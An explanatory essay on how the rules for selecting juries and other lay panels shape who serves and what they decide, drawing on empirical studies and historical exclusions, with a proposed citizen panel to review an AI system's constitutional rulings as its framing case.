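# Controlling the composition of lay review panels through selection rules

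## How lay panels are chosen, and where an AI interpreter comes in

A lay panel is a group of people without legal office who decide or review a legal question. The best-known kind is the jury, a group of ordinary citizens who hear the evidence in one trial and give a verdict. Officials draw the names of possible jurors from a public register, remove people whom the law disqualifies or excuses, question the others, and seat some of those who remain. Legislatures and courts write the rules for each step. These rules affect what sort of person is likely to serve, so whoever writes them can influence verdicts without speaking to a juror. The same problem would arise with a panel of citizens, so far only proposed, that could review the rulings of an AI system that interprets a constitution or similar founding text.

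### Why courts use lay people

*Judgment by Peers* (Hans, Diamond and colleagues, 2024), a review of the research, cites a global survey finding that close to two-thirds of countries give lay people some part in deciding criminal cases. American and English juries reach their verdicts without a judge in the room. In mixed courts, which are more common in continental Europe, lay and professional judges vote together. Japan's mixed courts have six citizens and three judges, and the majority must include at least one judge. England and Wales also have lay magistrates, who are volunteers and sit in twos or threes. Rwanda revived its village courts after the 1994 genocide, and by 2012 they had tried about 1.9 million cases.

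One reason for using lay people is that they can improve fact-finding. A group from the community is more likely than a single judge to bring a range of backgrounds, and its members can test one another's reading of the evidence. Another reason is legitimacy, since people may accept a verdict more readily when their neighbours gave it. Hans and colleagues report that countries with lay participation score higher on measures of democracy, and that the difference is clearest in countries with juries, but nobody knows whether lay participation causes any of it.

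The oldest political argument for lay panels is that they are independent of the state. Thomas Jefferson called trial by jury "the only anchor yet imagined by man" for holding a government to its constitution, a line that Missouri Courts still quote to prospective jurors. Modern evidence of this independence is mixed. Japan introduced its mixed court in 2009, after several wrongful convictions in death penalty cases and with a conviction rate of nearly 100 percent. The rate has not dropped below 98 percent since. Russia removed juries from political trials, ostensibly because jurors were biased against the government and open to intimidation, which suggests that juries there did not always side with the government.

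All three arguments depend on who sits on the jury. A jury drawn from one part of the community cannot bring in the knowledge of the rest, and a jury cannot check the government if the government chose its members.

### One jury, from register to verdict

Boone County, Missouri, publishes unusually full figures on its jurors at every stage of selection. In 2024, the county sent out 24,000 questionnaires, and 479 people served on a jury, according to the 13th Judicial Circuit of Missouri's *Jury Panel & Trial Data* (2024). The county held 35 jury trials that year.

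**Eligibility.** The state legislature decides who is eligible to serve. According to *Jury Basics*, from the 13th Judicial Circuit of Missouri, a juror must be at least 21, a US citizen, a resident of the county, and able to read, speak and understand English. Judges, active members of the military and people with a felony conviction whose civil rights the state has not restored may not serve. The court or the jury commissioners may also find a person incapable of serving because of illness, the only one of these conditions that requires much judgment.

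The **source list** is the register from which officials draw names. In most Missouri counties, a board made up of a judge, the clerk of the circuit court and the county clerk compiles it. The board sets its own rules of procedure, under a statute reproduced on FindLaw. The neighbouring section, FindLaw's *Master jury list*, requires the board to select names at random from at least two government records, such as the voter roll, driver's licence records and the property tax list. The list must cover at least 5 percent of the county's population. Federal courts start from state voter lists and add other records if voter lists alone do not give a representative result, according to U.S. Courts' *Juror Selection Process*. This practice is based on the fair cross-section requirement, the US constitutional rule that jury pools must come from a representative part of the community.

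**Summons.** In Missouri's two-step process, the court first mails a questionnaire to find out who qualifies, and later summons some of those who do for a particular week. Of Boone County's 24,000 questionnaires, 4,140 came back undeliverable and another 4,102 got no response. Over a third of the people on the mailing list therefore dropped out before the court had made any decision about them, more than twice as many as it disqualified or excused at this stage. The county was left with 12,246 eligible people, or 51 percent. That is close to the recent averages for two-step courts, which *Performance Measures for Jury Operations* (Hannaford-Agor and Moffett, 2023) puts at 48 to 50 percent.

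Most of those eligible people never entered a courtroom. The court kept some in reserve, told others that it did not need them that week, and asked 2,784 to report. A judge sets the number of jurors required, and the board specifies how to make the random draw, according to FindLaw's *Selection of jurors from qualified jury list*. If the draw is random, cuts like these shrink the group but change its make-up only by chance.

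**Excusal.** People who qualify may still ask to be excused. The court must excuse people aged 75 or over who apply, people who have served within the last two years, and health workers who certify that their absence would harm patients. It must also excuse anyone it judges would suffer extreme physical or financial hardship by serving. The court excused 1,851 people at the questionnaire stage and 133 more shortly before trial. Another 148 failed to appear, leaving 2,503 who reported.

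**Questioning.** The pool, which lawyers also call the venire, is the group of summoned people or volunteers from whom one panel is chosen. Boone County's pools had just under 70 people each, and the county calls them panels in its tables. The judge and lawyers question the pool to find out who can be impartial, a stage that American lawyers call voir dire. Practice differs between courtrooms. In *Voir Dire Practices in U.S. Courts*, Hannaford-Agor and Moffett (2023) surveyed judges and lawyers about their latest jury trials and found that lawyers did all or most of the questioning in 49 percent of state trials but only 17 percent of federal ones. Hans and colleagues note that trial courts in England, Canada and Australia skip this stage.

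Either side may challenge a candidate for cause, which means asking the judge to remove them for a stated reason, such as a family tie to a party. The judge decides whether the reason is good enough, and a higher court will rarely overturn the decision.

Each side may also use a limited number of **peremptory challenges**, or strikes, to remove candidates without giving a reason. Missouri law gives each side nine when the charge carries the death penalty, six for other crimes punishable by imprisonment in the penitentiary, two for lesser offences and three in a civil case, according to the statute text at FindLaw.

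**Seating.** The seated panel is the people who serve after all removals. In Boone County, 2,024 of the 2,503 people who reported went home without serving. The county does not publish how many of them the judge removed, how many the lawyers struck, and how many were not needed. Federal figures give some idea of the split. In U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts—National Petit Juror Service* (2025), 146,290 people were present for voir dire in the year to September 2025. Courts selected 21.6 percent of them, and judges and lawyers removed 37.9 percent by challenge. The other 40.5 percent were neither selected nor challenged, mostly because the court had filled the jury without them. The order in which names come up therefore matters, and an auditor should ask who sets it.

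The seated jury then hears the case. The judge instructs it on the law, and the jury decides the facts. Boone County's juries returned 33 criminal verdicts in 2024, 26 of them guilty.

### Packing a panel and writing the rules

At almost every step, one body writes the rule and somebody else applies it to a person. In Missouri the division looks roughly like this:

| Step | Who writes the rule | Who applies it |
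|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Legislature | Court and jury board |
| Source list | Legislature sets a minimum; board chooses the records | Board |
| Summons | Board specifies the random draw | Board's staff; judge sets the number |
| Excusal | Legislature lists the grounds | Court, with discretion over hardship |
| Questioning | Mostly the trial judge | Judge and lawyers |
| Removal for cause | Legislature and higher courts | Trial judge |
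| Peremptory challenge | Legislature sets the number | Lawyers on each side |

The two columns correspond to two kinds of control. People in the right-hand column can pack a panel, which means filling one panel for one case. A clerk packs a jury by leaving an awkward name out of the pool for tomorrow's trial, and a prosecutor does so by striking every Black candidate. Both choose between particular people with a particular case in mind.

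A rule-setter, the person or body that writes the selection rules, needs neither. Most American states admit jurors at 18, but Missouri's legislature chose 21, which keeps people aged 18 to 20 off every jury in the state. Steering means choosing selection rules in order to change what panels decide. The definition includes purpose because many rules tilt panels unintentionally. Hans and colleagues report that many American courts still rely on the voter roll alone. Those courts don't summon eligible citizens who never registered to vote. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia's *Public Notice on Process by Which Juror Names are Periodically and Randomly* (2025) describes a master list that the court rebuilds every four years. Someone who moves into the district just after a rebuild may wait years for a chance to serve. It would be odd to call that steering, but a rule-setter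 who wanted fewer newcomers on juries could use the same schedule without attracting much notice.

Packing tends to leave evidence in the case itself, such as a transcript or a list of struck names, but a tilted rule leaves very little in any single case. Suppose a group makes up 20 percent of a county, and a rule cuts its share of the pools to 10 percent. If a court seats twelve people at random, the chance that none of them belongs to the group rises from about 7 percent (0.8 to the twelfth power) to about 28 percent (0.9 to the twelfth power). In a county with 35 trials a year, about ten juries would have no member of the group, instead of two or three. Because such juries occur under either rule, no defendant can prove the tilt from his own jury. An auditor needs to compare the pools from many trials with a reliable count of the population.

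The remedies also differ. A new trial can remedy a packed jury, but a biased selection rule continues to skew panels until someone with authority over the rule changes it, and that is often the body that wrote it.

Some arrangements fall between the two. German communities are supposed to list candidates for lay judge, but in practice the political parties propose them. The parties choose people by name, as a packer would, but those people then serve a fixed term and hear many cases that nobody could have foreseen.

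Courts hold much of the power to write selection rules. Under the U.S. Code's *Plan for random jury selection*, each federal district court writes its own plan, which a reviewing panel of judges must approve before it takes effect. Two of the three members of Missouri's board come from the court. This degree of court control is tolerable in an ordinary trial, where the jury judges a defendant and the court is meant to be neutral, but it would be much harder to defend if the panel were reviewing the court itself.

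### An AI interpreter and its review panel

In a community whose founding text is fixed and hard to amend, an AI system, here called the AI interpreter, might have authority to say what the text means in particular cases. Because the words stay the same while new cases keep arriving, most of the power lies in interpretation. Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that AI models already resemble judges in that both extend the patterns of past decisions to new cases, and that when several readings fit those decisions equally well, something else has to settle the choice. For judges, Caputo's answer is considerations such as justice, policy or principle, which raises the question of whose values count.

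A review panel would be a group of lay citizens with the power to check the AI interpreter's rulings and to refer them back or overturn them. No such panel exists, so any account of how one would behave has to be based on juries and other human decision-making bodies.

The closest existing practice is the written constitution, a list of principles that some developers use to train their models. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares applying these principles to a court's work, and describes a project in which Anthropic, an AI developer, used input from around 1,000 Americans to produce a "public constitution". *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2025) defends such citizen involvement as a source of legitimacy, though helping to write a constitution differs from reviewing how a model interprets it.

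Two proposals come closer to review. A piece in Lawfare sketches a court-like mechanism for disputes over a model's constitution, with a button that lets any user flag a response. *Benching the Ref* (2024) proposes a people's assembly to review human judges' landmark constitutional decisions, alongside other citizen bodies that would rely on sortition, the selection of people for public tasks by lot. Together, the two proposals would resemble a review panel.

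Selection would matter more for a review panel than for a jury. An American jury finds facts and takes the law from the judge, and its verdict sets no precedent. A review panel would rule on what the text means, and if later cases had to follow its rulings, the effects of an imbalance in its membership could build up over the years. The panel might also look more like a citizens' assembly than a jury. Noema's *A Way To Return The Constitution To The People* describes these assemblies as larger than juries, with more structured deliberation and the power to call in experts. Organisers of such a body may want to add quotas, each a rule that someone must write to set the minimum and maximum number of members with a given trait. Argentine provinces already require equal numbers of men and women on their juries.

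An independent panel needs more than independent selection, because citizens might defer to a fluent AI system much as lay judges on mixed courts rarely disagree with the professionals beside them. But without independent selection, other safeguards would do little. If the operator of the AI interpreter decides who is eligible, which register to use and what counts as bias, only people admitted under the operator's rules can overturn the interpreter's rulings. The rulings they left standing would carry the authority of a citizens' review, which could make it harder for the public to object than if there were no panel. The operator and the government are the best equipped to run the selection, since the operator knows the system and the government holds the registers, but they also have the most to gain from skewing it.

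## How much the make-up of a panel changes its decisions

Controlling the selection rules is useful only if different panels would decide the same case differently. The best evidence comes from criminal courts where chance determines who is available to serve. In two Florida counties, having one or two Black people in a jury pool of about 27 lowered the conviction rate of Black defendants by ten percentage points. Researchers found no effect for some other traits and charges.

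### Why comparing verdicts misleads

A 2001 study of 340 death penalty trials by William Bowers and colleagues found that juries with a higher proportion of white members were more likely to sentence Black defendants to death. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2010), in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, cite this result but warn against reading it as cause and effect, because lawyers choose jurors with the case in mind. A prosecutor may try harder to shape the jury when the evidence is weak, and a skilled defence lawyer may both obtain a more sympathetic jury and argue the case better. Either would produce a correlation between a jury's make-up and its verdict even if the jurors' backgrounds made no difference.

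This distortion appears in real data. In *The Effect of Own-Gender Jurors on Conviction Rates*, Hoekstra and Street (2021) checked whether the number of women on a jury was related to facts that predate jury selection, such as the charge and the defendant's age. Nine of their 24 comparisons showed a relationship at the 10 percent significance level, whereas chance alone would produce two or three.

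Mock trials control for differences between cases by giving every participant the same case and varying only the defendant's race. But the participants are often white college students who read a one-page summary and decide alone, with nobody's freedom at stake. The results also conflict. White participants treated white defendants more leniently in some experiments, more severely in others, and no differently in the rest.

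A better method is to look at the pool instead of the jury. In the Florida counties that Anwar and colleagues studied, a computer program picks names at random from driver's licence records and later divides the people who turn up among trials. The program has no information about the defendants, so chance determines whether a defendant gets an older pool, or one with no Black members. If conviction rates differ between defendants with different kinds of pool, the pool is the likely cause. Anwar and colleagues tested whether the draw was random by comparing the pools with the characteristics of cases and defendants. Only two of 48 comparisons were significant at the 5 percent level, about what chance would produce.

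### Race in the pool

Few courts keep the records this method needs. Anwar and colleagues wrote to every felony court in fifteen states, and most replied that they did not collect the data, had not kept it or could not release it. Sarasota and Lake counties in Florida supplied records of felony trials between 2000 and 2010. The main analysis covers 712 trials, 333 with a Black defendant and 379 with a white one. Pools had about 27 members, and juries had six, plus up to two alternates. In 36 percent of trials, the pool had no Black members. The table shows the share of defendants convicted of at least one charge.

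| | No Black member in the pool | At least one Black member in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 81% | 71% |
| White defendants | 66% | 73% |

After allowing for the age and sex of the pool, the county and the year, the gap between Black and white defendants was 16 points when the pool had no Black member and disappeared when it had at least one. The gap was widest for drug charges, at almost 25 points. The make-up of the pool had no statistically significant effect for property crimes.

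The conviction rates in the two rows of the table changed in opposite directions. If Black jurors were more lenient than white jurors toward all defendants, the rates would have fallen for both groups of defendants. Jurors of at least one race must therefore have interpreted the evidence differently, or required more or less of it, depending on the defendant's race. The study can't show which pools produced more accurate verdicts, because it didn't measure the strength of the evidence.

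These figures allow a rough estimate of a selection rule's effect. Black people made up 3.9 percent of pool members. At that rate, about 34 percent of pools of 27 would have no Black member by chance (0.961 to the 27th power), which is close to the observed share. If a new rule halved the rate, about 59 percent of pools would have none. The conviction rate for Black defendants would then rise by about 2.5 points, assuming that only the presence or absence of a Black pool member matters. The rate can easily move that much by chance in a sample of 333 trials, so an auditor who looked only at verdicts would probably miss the change. Yet Black defendants in the extra quarter of trials with no Black pool member would face a conviction rate ten points higher. Sentences may also change. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2021), in *Unequal Jury Representation and Its Consequences*, estimate that equal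 representation of neighbourhoods would halve Black defendants' median sentence.

Flanagan (2018), in *Race, Gender, and Juries*, also used the random make-up of jury pools, this time in North Carolina. His data cover about 737 felony trials, according to an interview on KANW, a public radio station. Juries drawn from pools with a higher share of white men were more likely to convict Black men relative to white men, which fits the Florida pattern. Juries drawn from pools with more Black men were more likely to acquit all defendants, including white ones. In Florida, by contrast, white defendants did worse when the pool had a Black member. Black defendants did better in both studies when the pool had more Black people, but the results for white defendants differed, so a rule-setter could not safely assume that the whole result from one state would hold in the other.

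### How people who never serve affect the verdict

A Black juror served in only about 40 percent of the Florida trials where the pool had a Black member. Yet the gap in conviction rates closed, on average, across all of those trials. Anwar and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of strikes.

Suppose a pool has ten candidates, ranked from 1 (least ready to convict) to 10 (most ready), and each side has two strikes. The prosecutor strikes 1 and 2, the defence strikes 9 and 10, and candidates 3 to 8 form the jury. Now replace candidate 5 with a newcomer who is even less ready to convict than candidate 1. The prosecutor strikes the newcomer and candidate 1, so candidate 2 joins the jury. The newcomer never serves, but the average rank of the jurors falls from 5.5 to 5.

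Something similar would happen in Florida if Black candidates were, on average, less ready to convict a Black defendant. A prosecutor who strikes a Black candidate gives up the chance to strike a white candidate with similar views. Real lawyers have to guess these views from appearance and a few answers, so the effect would be less clear-cut than in the example.

The evidence for this indirect effect is suggestive. In trials where a Black juror served, the gap between Black and white defendants was 16.6 points smaller than in other trials. Where the pool had a Black member, whether or not that person served, it was 16.4 points smaller. If only the jurors mattered, the second figure should be much lower than the first, because most pools with a Black member produced no Black juror. But the first figure comes from comparing seated juries, so it has the same problems as other such comparisons.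 Anwar and colleagues mention that white jurors' attitudes may also shift through contact with Black members of the pool before the trial.

A court should keep records of its pools as well as its juries for auditors to examine, because a rule that changes the source list or the summons can change verdicts even if the jurors look much the same as before. The effect in the example would not occur on a panel chosen without strikes, where the make-up of the pool would matter mainly through the people chosen from it.

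### Differences that a head count misses

Two pools with the same mix of race, age and sex can still see a case differently. Kostyshak and Sukhatme (2025) studied such differences indirectly in *Down to the Last Strike*. A lawyer who questions a pool notices things that courts do not record, such as a candidate's annoyance or avoidance of eye contact. If she dislikes what she sees, she will tend to use all her strikes. The researchers therefore compared trials in which the defence used its last strike with trials in which it had one left, reasoning that defendants in the first group had drawn worse pools.

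The data cover 567 cases from one large, racially diverse Florida county between January 2015 and September 2017. Each side had three, six or ten strikes, depending on the charge. The defence used all of its strikes in 185 cases and all but one in 125. Defendants whose lawyers used every strike were convicted on a share of their charges about 12 percentage points higher than those whose lawyers had one left, even though their lawyers had removed one more candidate. The difference was about 19 points for Black defendants. For other defendants it was 4 to 7 points, which could be due to chance. This does not establish that the effect is larger for Black defendants, because the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant either.

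The causal claim holds only if the two sets of trials are alike, on average, in everything that affects the outcome except the jury. They might not be if, for example, weak lawyers use more strikes and also lose more often, or if lawyers facing strong evidence try harder to change the jury. Kostyshak and Sukhatme controlled for the lawyers' experience and law schools, the type of charge, the judge, and the kinds of evidence listed in police affidavits, and the estimate hardly changed. They also compared defendants who stopped one strike short with those who stopped two short and found no difference, though one should have appeared if heavy use of strikes were merely a sign of a bad case.

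These checks make the assumption fairly credible, though a lawyer may know things about her client's case that aren't in any affidavit. The result also depends somewhat on the definition of a loss. When the researchers counted a conviction on any charge as a loss, the effect among cases that reached a verdict shrank a little and was no longer statistically significant.

The effect of running out of strikes stayed about the same size when the researchers added the pool's race, sex, age, estimated income and party registration to the analysis. Much of what the lawyers were reacting to was therefore differences between people in the same demographic group, such as two white men of thirty. A panel could match the population on every recorded trait and still lean one way, and a rule-setter with information about people's attitudes could produce that lean while publishing balanced demographic figures.

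### Age and sex

Age has attracted less legal attention than race or sex, and American lawyers may openly strike potential jurors because of their age. In *The Role of Age in Jury Selection and Trial Outcomes*, Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2012) used the Sarasota and Lake County trials again to test whether age affects verdicts. Juries convicted 79 percent of defendants when the average age of the pool was 50 or more, and 68 percent when it was below 50. These are largely the same trials as in the study of race, so the two results should not count as evidence from separate places.

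The lawyers behaved as if they expected older jurors to convict more often. In Lake County, the prosecution struck candidates with an average age of 47.1, while the defence struck candidates with an average age of 51.6. The pattern was reversed for female defendants, whose estimated conviction rate was 71 percent with older pools and 95 percent with younger ones. Women were only about 8 percent of defendants, however, so this is weak evidence at most.

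The same study estimates that a jury with an average age above 50 is 15 percentage points more likely to convict than a younger one. This estimate depends on the assumption that the age of the pool affects verdicts only by changing who serves, which the study's account of strikes gives reason to doubt. The comparison between pools is safer because it doesn't need this assumption.

It is also unclear whether age itself makes older people convict more often. In survey data from 1972 to 2010, the authors found that Americans' views on crime and politics become more conservative with age, especially between 20 and 40. The reason matters little for steering juries. Whatever it is, Missouri's minimum age of 21 makes juries slightly older, and its right to be excused at 75 makes them slightly younger.

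The evidence on sex is narrower. Hoekstra and Street studied 1,481 cases from Palm Beach and Hillsborough counties in Florida between 2014 and 2016, using the random order of candidates within each pool. The court fills the jury from the front of the line, so in a pool of 30, the first person had a 38 percent chance of serving and the last had 2 percent. The researchers combined each candidate's sex with the chance of serving from that position to calculate the expected number of women on each jury before the lawyers had struck anyone.

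On drug charges, one more expected juror of the defendant's own sex lowered the conviction rate by about 30 percentage points. The effect came mainly from female defendants and remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing several kinds of charge. However, one extra juror out of six is a large change, and chance usually produces a smaller one. The researchers found no effect for driving, property or violent offences, or for all charges together. Their overall estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect even a third as large as the effect of race in Sarasota and Lake.

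So an average over all cases can hide a strong effect in one category. Hoekstra and Street point to a similar result in England, where the first women on juries did not change the overall conviction rate but raised it in sex offence cases. In both instances, an auditor who tested only the overall rate would have cleared the rule.

### Party and discussion

Race, age and sex are at best rough guides to what people think. Party membership is a better guide, and Sweden's courts offer a way to test its effect on decisions. Serious criminal cases there go to one professional judge and three lay judges, called nämndemän. People put themselves forward, a political party nominates them, and the municipality or county council appoints them for four years. Each party's share of the lay judges matches its share of representation in the area. The court assigns lay judges to cases essentially at random,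 so researchers can directly compare panels with different party make-ups.

*Politics in the Courtroom* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2015) examined more than 950 cases of crimes against the person in Gothenburg from 2009 to 2012. When the panel included a member of the Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party, the conviction rate for defendants with Arabic-sounding names was 17 percentage points higher. When it included a member of the Left Party, which has a feminist platform, the rate in cases with a female victim was 14 points higher. The effect of each party's members depended on who the defendant or victim was, in line with the party's programme, and did not reflect general toughness or leniency on crime.

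Lay judges are appointed in proportion to party strength, so a party that gains council seats also gains places on the court. An election could therefore change the prospects of particular defendants even if the criminal law and the rule for choosing lay judges stayed the same.

Swedish verdicts need not be unanimous, and the court records dissents, so the researchers could compare how the same lay judge voted with different colleagues. Centrist lay judges, especially inexperienced ones, tended to vote more like a far-left or far-right colleague when they sat with one. This was partly persuasion and partly a wish to avoid a pointless dissent when the outcome was already clear. Most of the effect of far-left and far-right members on verdicts remained in a simulation that removed their influence on colleagues, so it came mainly from their own votes. At least a third of the Left Party members'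 influence on colleagues was of the kind that could change a verdict, compared with hardly any of the Sweden Democrats' influence.

Experiments suggest that a mixed group can also change how its members think before anyone tries to persuade them. In a 2006 study, the psychologist Samuel Sommers formed all-white and racially mixed mock juries from people eligible for jury service and gave them a rape case with a Black defendant. According to Anwar and colleagues, the mixed juries deliberated longer, discussed more of the facts and asked more about missing evidence. They were also more likely to talk about issues such as racial profiling, and white members often raised the subject. White members of mixed juries were less likely to vote for conviction than members of all-white juries, even in a vote taken before discussion.

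This was a mock trial, so the stakes were low, but the participants were eligible citizens who deliberated as a group. The result is also a reason to be careful with calculations that treat each panel member as a fixed vote, because replacing one member may change how the others approach the case.

### From verdicts to the meaning of a text

Most of these effects come from cases that could have gone either way. Prosecutors tend to drop weak cases, and defendants facing strong evidence usually plead guilty, as almost 90 percent of defendants in US federal courts did at the time of the first Florida study. The make-up of a jury would presumably matter less if every case went to trial. A review panel that checked a random sample of an AI interpreter's rulings might find most of them easy, so its membership would make little difference. If it heard only disputed rulings, the evidence from trials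 would apply more closely.

The evidence also comes from few places. The studies of age, sex and strikes, and the first study of race, all use Florida counties, where juries in ordinary criminal trials have six members. Anwar and colleagues caution that their result for race may not hold where Black people make up more of the population. Kostyshak and Sukhatme could not repeat the test in their more diverse county because only 18 of its 567 pools had no Black member.

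The largest gap in this evidence is that none of these studies tested how lay people interpret legal texts, since juries decide whether a defendant committed a crime. The closest evidence concerns professional judges. According to the research that Anwar and colleagues review in their Swedish study, the politics of American judges generally affect their decisions in areas such as environmental regulation, labour law and abortion, where much depends on how a judge reads a statute or the constitution. Lay people, who have no judicial career, might be less partisan than judges, or they might be more partisan because they have less training to restrain them.

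It is also unclear which traits would matter. Disagreement over a founding text might follow religion, or attachment to the community's founders, more closely than race, age or sex. In Gothenburg, party mattered most when a party's programme was relevant to the case. Before setting quotas or auditing a pool, a review panel's designers would need to find out what divides people over the text.

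## Deciding who is eligible: property, race and sex

A panel's designer first decides who is eligible, and no later step can undo that choice, because even a fair lottery draws only from eligible people. For most of the jury's history, lawmakers admitted only men with property, and in parts of the United States only white men. They usually argued that everyone else would make poor jurors.

### Property in England and Ireland

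Under the County Juries Act 1825, a man aged 21 to 60 could serve on an English jury if he owned land worth £10 a year or held a long lease worth £20. He also qualified if he paid local tax on premises assessed at £20 (£30 in London), or lived in a house with at least fifteen windows. Hanly (2021), in *Jury Selection in Victorian England*, used Gloucestershire court records to find out who came to court under these rules. Of the 605 men summoned for ordinary trial juries in 1826, 1850 and 1875, nearly half were farmers, over a third were skilled workers and about an eighth were retailers. Unskilled workers never made up more than 3 percent. Parliament repealed almost all of the Act in 1971 and 1972, and English jurors now come from the electoral register.

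In Ireland, the property rule also worked as a religious one. About 80 percent of the population was Catholic, but older laws against Catholics had left many without legal title to freehold land in their own names. According to *The Politics of Jury Trials in Nineteenth-Century Ireland* (Howlin, 2015), the property qualification kept most Catholics off the jury lists. The sheriff, who chose which of the listed men to summon, could leave out many of the rest.

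Thomas O'Hagan, the first Catholic Lord Chancellor of Ireland since 1688, set out to change both rules. Under the UK Parliament's *Juries (Ireland) Act 1871*, a man qualified if the official valuation of the property he occupied reached a set amount. The government had proposed £30, but the House of Commons lowered it to £20 in most of the countryside and to as little as £12 in some towns. Tenants who rented from year to year could now serve, which in practice brought in more small farmers and more Catholics. The Act also required sheriffs to take names from the list in alphabetical rotation.

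The new rules took effect in January 1873, and complaints reached Parliament within weeks. According to Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, the Earl of Limerick read out a report from the criminal court in County Clare claiming that many of the jurors could not speak English and that "numbers could neither read nor write". O'Hagan replied with a letter from a court official. The official had noticed one man who spoke no English, whom the court had set aside, and another who could not write, but he allowed that there might have been others among the 234 men on the list.

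In the Commons debate of March 1873, also in Hansard, Henry Bruen, the MP for Carlow, described a drunk juror at a murder trial and old men who had pawned their coats to pay for their stay at court. Another MP answered that juries in Cork and Kerry had done well, and cited a judge who said that gentlemen of property in the south had not turned up when summoned. Some of the change in who sat on juries therefore came from wealthy men staying away.

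The government defended the rotation but conceded that the threshold was probably too low. Parliament raised it for rural land to £30 in 1873 and £40 in 1876, according to the Law Reform Commission's *Jury Service* (2010), a review of Irish jury law. That year it also introduced an English literacy requirement and lowered the threshold for private homes and offices, which would have shifted eligibility from farmers to townspeople. According to Hansard, an MP later told the Commons that the average valuation of an Irish holding was £20, and only £11 in the western province of Connaught. The new threshold for farmers, which did not mention religion, was thus twice the national average.

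Howlin reports that many of the new jurors were reluctant to convict in cases arising from land disputes, partly from sympathy with the defendants and partly from fear. But the Land War, the worst of these conflicts, cannot explain why Parliament raised the threshold, because it began afterwards, in 1879. The wider qualification's effect on verdicts is also hard to isolate, because the same Act had ended the sheriffs' freedom to choose jurors and rural juries already had a reputation for acquitting.

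After independence, Ireland kept a property test in its Juries Act 1927. In 1963, only 84,000 of the country's roughly 2.8 million people were eligible. Máirín de Burca and Mary Anderson, two members of the Irish Women's Liberation Movement, challenged the Act after police arrested them outside the parliament in 1971. In *De Burca v Attorney General*, decided in December 1975 and reported in 1976, the Irish Supreme Court struck down both the property test and the Act's rule on women. Within three months, parliament passed a new Act that draws jurors from the electoral register.

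One of the judges, Séamus Henchy, set out a test that designers elsewhere could use. A rule fails if it excludes a group whose members might bring "beliefs, standards, or attitudes" that the remaining jurors lack, unless the exclusion is based on capacity or social function. He was particularly concerned about trials for damaging property, because only ratepayers could sit on the jury and they could be liable to contribute to the cost of the damage. The test applies to a rule's operation as well as its intent, so it also covers rules that unintentionally bias a panel.

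### Race and the test of good character

Until 1880, West Virginia limited jury service by law to white men. Gillman, Graber and Whittington recount in *American Constitutionalism* how a Black defendant convicted of murder challenged this law in *Strauder v. West Virginia* and won by seven votes to two in the US Supreme Court. The Court soon applied the same principle to officials. In *Ex Parte State of Virginia* (1880), it upheld Congress's power to act against a county judge accused of leaving qualified Black men off his jury lists. In *Neal v. Delaware* (1881), it ruled that such exclusion was unlawful even if no state law authorised it.

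Although these rulings left little room for all-white juries, covert exclusion continued in the South and the border states for at least 55 years, according to an encyclopedia article on *Strauder v. West Virginia*. Exclusion usually relied on a character test that did not mention race.

The US Supreme Court considered Alabama's jury selection rule in *Norris v. Alabama* (1935). Clarence Norris, one of nine Black youths charged with rape in Jackson County in 1931, had been sentenced to death. State law required each county's jury commission to list the men who were "generally reputed to be honest and intelligent" and esteemed in the community for their character and judgment.

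In Jackson County, a clerk began with a preliminary list of all male citizens aged 21 to 65, taken from voter and tax records and apparently the telephone directory. The letters "col." marked the Black men. The commissioners then went through the list with helpers from each district and, without any examination, put the men they thought well of on the final roll.

The county had 666 Black men over 21, about 8 percent of all men of that age. Lifelong residents as old as 76 testified that they could not remember any Black jurors. Alabama's highest court still found no proof of discrimination. It reasoned that the legal standard was high, and that the commission had wide discretion and had not discussed race. The commission had also left out more white men of the right age than there were Black people in the county.

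A vague test makes this defence very hard to answer, because when officials pass over most people without giving reasons, no single omission looks suspicious. Norris's lawyers got around this by naming at least thirty Black men who they said were qualified, including school trustees and property owners. They then asked a commissioner whether he had ever rejected a Black man because of age, illness, bad character or inability to read English. He could not recall doing so, and said that Black men were "never discussed", so the commission had passed over them without ever applying the test.

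The roll contained the names of six Black people when the state produced it in court. A handwriting expert testified, and no one disputed, that someone had written those names over red lines drawn after the roll was complete.

Norris's trial had taken place in a different county, Morgan, where 18 percent of the population was Black. A court clerk there said that officials had called about 2,500 people for jury service during his four years in office, none of them Black. A commissioner in Morgan County did claim to have judged Black men by the legal standard. In testimony reproduced by Oxford University Press, he said he knew of none in the county who was "generally reputed to be honest and intelligent". Whether a man met this test of reputation depended on the commissioners' opinion. Defence witnesses, some of them college graduates, named nearly 200 Black men who they said were qualified,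 including many businessmen and property owners.

The Supreme Court ruled for Norris in 1935, but Alabama kept the test, with the same wording. Black residents of Greene County later challenged it, and in *Carter v. Jury Commission of Greene County* (1970) the Court declined to strike it down. Officials could keep using the test unless someone proved that they were using it to discriminate, which left defendants and their lawyers to detect the discrimination.

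### Sex and the opt-in rule

Lawmakers openly barred women from juries for much longer. Utah was the first American state to admit them, in 1898, and three states still refused in 1962. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2017) recount in *A Jury of Her Peers* that defenders of excluding women said they lacked experience of the world and were too delicate for some kinds of evidence.

Some legislatures replaced the bar on women with an opt-in rule, under which a woman could serve only if she applied. Under Ireland's 1927 Act, which had such a rule, nine women applied in the ten years to 1974, officials called five, and three served. Florida had a similar rule when Gwendolyn Hoyt stood trial for killing her husband. About 220 of the roughly 46,000 women on her county's voter roll had volunteered. An all-male jury convicted her. In *Hoyt v. Florida* (1961), the US Supreme Court upheld the rule, reasoning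 that a state could spare women a duty that might interfere with family life.

An opt-in rule is easy to defend because it bars nobody from serving. An Irish High Court judge used that argument in 1973 when he first rejected de Burca's claim. But few people of either sex volunteer for jury duty. Hanly describes Victorian Englishmen who bribed officials to tear up their summonses, and a London clerk who sold protection from jury service for an annual subscription. If only one group has to apply, nearly all of its members will be missing from the pool, and whoever set the rule can say they chose not to serve.

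*Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975) ended such rules in the United States. Women were 53 percent of the people eligible for jury service in Billy Taylor's judicial district. In about eleven months, officials in his parish had drawn 1,800 names for jury pools, and only 12 were women. The Court held that Taylor could challenge the exclusion of women even though he was a man, because the fair cross-section requirement protects every defendant. The Irish Supreme Court reached a similar result in *De Burca* later that year.

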